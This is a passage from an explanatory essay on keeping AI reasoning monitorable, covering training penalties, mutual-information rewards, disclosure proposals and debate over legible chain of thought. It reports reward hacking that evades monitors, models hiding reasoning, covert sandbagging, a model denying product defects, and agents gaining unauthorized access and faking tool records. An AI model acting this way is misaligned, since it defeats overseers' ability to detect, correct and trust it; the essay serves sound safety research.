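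Architecture can also encourage a model to write out more of its reasoning. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes teaching a model to stop a forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict. An ordinary model runs all its layers even to produce a predictable "the", and the filler-token experiments showed that models can use such positions for other computation. Shorter passes would reduce the hidden computation available, so the model might have to write more.

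### How a penalty can remove evidence

Among training decisions, researchers have worried longest about whether to reward a model for reasoning that looks good. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the reasoning of stronger models on coding tasks to look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. GPT-4o detected hacks much better when it read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. A developer might then want to penalize a model whenever its reasoning reveals a hack.

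Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 when its program passes the tests, and the developer subtracts 1 if the model's reasoning reveals cheating. Honest attempts pass only 20% of the time, while cheating always passes.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

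Without the penalty, training rewards cheating whether or not the model hides it, so a monitor can still find it in the text. Adding the penalty makes hidden cheating earn the most reward. The developer would then see fewer admissions and might conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

This doesn't happen every time. The Alignment Forum post *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that models learned to hide their reasoning in some earlier studies, while in others the reasoning stayed legible under similar pressure. In the example, the result would change if honest attempts nearly always passed, because the model would have little to gain from cheating. It would also change if the model never tried cheating silently, since training can only reinforce what a model does.

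OpenAI tries to reward outcomes without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki says the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to keep the two separate. A company that shows raw reasoning to customers has an incentive to make it presentable. He adds that the separation is getting harder to maintain because models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

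Pressure can also affect reasoning indirectly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cite one experiment in which training only on outputs taught models to obscure their reasoning on new tasks. In another, a model became less open in its reasoning after reading documents about a monitor that might get it shut down, even though its reasoning was never penalized. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic accidentally applied training pressure to the chain of thought.

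### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues' own proposal is to reward reasoning for what it reveals about the output, without judging whether it looks good. The model answers each prompt $x$ several times, producing chains of thought $z_1$ to $z_n$ and outputs $o_1$ to $o_n$. The reward for the $i$-th attempt is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|} \log \frac{p_{i,i}}{\text{average of } p_{i,1}, \dots, p_{i,n}},$$

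where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the output and $p_{i,k}$ is the probability that the model gives to output $o_i$ after the prompt and chain $z_k$. The numerator uses the reasoning that actually came before the output. The denominator averages over all the chains the model wrote for that prompt.

Suppose the first of four chains led to the one-token output "yes". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after that chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is $\log(0.9/0.3)$, or about 1.1. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after all four chains, the reward is 0, because a reader learns nothing about the answer from the reasoning beyond what the prompt already showed.

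Averaged over many attempts, this reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. An earlier paper from the same group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), showed that a monitor needs some mutual information to work and must also be able to extract it.

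A private code could satisfy the reward perfectly. The probabilities come from the model itself, not from a human reader, so the model with the shuffled vocabulary would earn just as much for "violin under Tuesday moss the" as for a multiplication in ordinary symbols. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a constraint:

$$\max_\theta \; R_{\text{MI}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\chi^2}^{\text{cond}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon$$

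$R_{\text{MI}}$ is the average reward over the least informative 75% of chains, so the model can't improve its score just by making its clearest reasoning even clearer. The divergence $D$ compares the outputs of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with those of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, after the same prompt and the same reasoning. If the original would follow a certain chain with answer A or B equally often, and the new model chooses A 90% of the time, the divergence for that chain is

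$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.5} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.5} - 1 = 0.64.$$

The experiments described here used a budget $\epsilon$ between 0.4 and 1. A model that gave "violin" a new meaning would respond differently to old sentences containing the word, and would quickly use up the budget. The constraint therefore keeps words close to the meanings they had in the original model, which learned them from people, but it can't remove a code that the original model already used.

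They first tried to repair models whose reasoning had become less informative. One was the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to keep its reasoning short. Another language model rated how complete and legible GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was on hard science questions, and the average score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 after that training. Training the model again to repair its reasoning recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

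The other two repairs were to models that had learned to misbehave. A small coding model cheated on its tests while evading a monitor, and a customer-support model had learned from documents to deny product defects and obscure its reasons. Both "after" columns show results from training with $\epsilon$ at 0.4.

| Model | Misbehavior before | After | Share the monitor caught before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
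| Coding (Qwen2.5-7B) | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support (GPT-OSS-120B) | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying these rates shows that undetected cheating fell from about 85% to 17% of coding runs, and undetected denials from about 34% to 2% of the runs with a defect. In coding, the monitor caught more of the cheating without the constraint (54.5%), but it also flagged 20.1% of the honest solutions, compared with 3.9% with the constraint. Only 20.7% of the solutions were correct without the constraint, compared with 48.6% with it.

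The model's conduct changed along with its reasoning. In the coding case, most of the improvement came from the model writing different reasoning. Given that reasoning, the original model would also have written correct code. This is a good outcome, but it means the method doesn't simply expose the model's earlier conduct. A company that used it to investigate a misbehaving model might change the behavior it wanted to study.

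The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter model that nobody had deliberately damaged. A monitor read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. On three sets of harmful requests, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 64–68% to 70–75%. Anwar and colleagues haven't yet shown that such gains persist after further training, or that they extend to stronger agents whose reasoning has become uninformative without deliberate damage.

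*Learning to Be Monitored* takes a more direct approach by rewarding the model for a monitor's correct verdicts. The monitor reads the reasoning without the final answer and predicts whether a particular outcome occurred, such as a deliberately wrong answer. The model earns 4 points if the monitor correctly predicts that the outcome occurred, 0 if it correctly predicts that it didn't, and −2 if the monitor is wrong. A model can therefore earn more by misbehaving openly than by behaving well, and the paper acknowledges that the reward doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its general accuracy. Training also depends on one monitor's judgments, whereas Anwar's method uses no monitor.

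### What developers could disclose

Even with these training methods, outsiders would not know what a company has built. In September, people had to judge Astra from one anonymous source and one sentence about depth. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the first news report, describes several kinds of evidence that companies could share, each with different gaps.

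| What a company publishes | What outsiders would learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque serial depth | How much sequential work the design allows between readable tokens | Training that makes the text misleading |
| Performance without written reasoning | What the model can do unseen | Deliberate underperformance |
| Changes to the architecture | Whether the model loops or passes vectors to other agents | How much the model uses these routes |
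| Monitorability tests | How often monitors catch known misbehavior | Situations the tests don't cover |

A company can act on a depth figure while it can still choose another design. Redwood suggests protecting trade secrets by reporting depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, with both calculated by the same published method. Outside evaluators could interview employees to check the figure without seeing the architecture, and employees would also have a way to report false claims.

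A model's performance without reasoning depends on its training as well as its design. Redwood would compare growth in this performance with growth in overall capability. If past models gained about one point on each scale at a time, and a new training method added eight points without reasoning but only two overall, the method would warrant investigation. Such scores need careful interpretation because they can be inflated. The UK AI Security Institute warned that its own result for Astra might be too high if the test questions had appeared in the training data.

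Redwood wants the reports to also cover internal prototypes that match the best public models of six months earlier. Otherwise the public might learn of a new architecture only after a company had built its products around it. Redwood also wants companies to publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. OpenAI already promises in its system card not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that alignment generalizes, but it doesn't specify the limit.

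The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, as the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* notes, but companies that sign it must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the EU's AI Office. The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which Pachocki also signed, had asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, argues that the EU reporting requirement turns this request into an official filing.

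The code seems to require less than that. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into the chain of thought as one of several measures a company can use to reduce risk, along with filtering training data or releasing a model in stages, so a company could apparently choose others and let its models' reasoning become less readable. However, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) directs signatories to consider the system's architecture and the computing resources available when the model runs, which could include extra loops.

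The timing also differs from Redwood's proposal. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the code's risk process applies at major deployment decisions, such as before a release in the EU or a significant update. An internal prototype could therefore go unreported for longer. Because the report goes to the AI Office, outside scientists might still have to rely on a company's public statements.

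Disclosure also matters after something goes wrong. O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026), an article in the legal magazine Lawfare, that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that companies shouldn't give up scrutiny to gain capability. They begin with the AI break-ins of 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

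That case shows why investigators need more than a list of actions. Greenblatt, who helped investigate it, says the investigation relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. The agents had also faked some records of the software tools they used. If they had planned their actions in hidden states, investigators would have had a partly falsified record of what the agents did and no text about why. They would have found it harder to tell an intentional attack from a malfunction, or to decide what the company should have noticed.

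### The case against relying on readable reasoning

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks the industry shouldn't make legible reasoning a principle. He considers it too fragile to be a long-term safeguard and expects any strategy that depends on it to fail eventually. A colleague who posts as "roon" predicts that within a year, monitors based on hidden states will work at least as well as those that read the chain of thought. On this view, time spent protecting the chain of thought delays work on methods that could replace it.

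OpenAI's results support part of this argument. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can evade OpenAI's monitors in some sabotage tests when told to, and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Close monitoring of Astra's actions worked better. In the sabotage tests that Mowshowitz describes, Astra mostly failed to get past it, even when it could keep its plans out of its reasoning.

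But a model's actions may not reveal that it is deliberately doing badly on a safety test, since it may take no forbidden action and its wrong answers look like honest mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this covertly, even by reading its reasoning. Testers might still notice if the model failed at tasks much easier than others it had solved.

The remaining option is to read hidden states, but Greenblatt doubts that methods for doing so will be good enough within a year. If they did overtake written reasoning in that time, he thinks it would be mainly because written reasoning had lost its value. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation argues against Achiam that a useful technique is still worth having even if it will eventually break, especially when nobody has a replacement. Achiam replies that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique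 is itself a bad strategy.

The two kinds of work may help each other. When Anwar and colleagues trained a model to reason more informatively, text monitors improved, and so did activation probes, whose balanced accuracy on one set of harmful requests rose from 71% to 80%. Pachocki wants to combine the approaches by training monitors that have direct access to a network's internals.

Some of these choices are also harder for a company to reverse than others. A developer that keeps reasoning readable can still adopt better probes later. Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, warns that once large groups of agents communicate in vectors because it is more efficient, companies would find it very costly to return to models that think in language.
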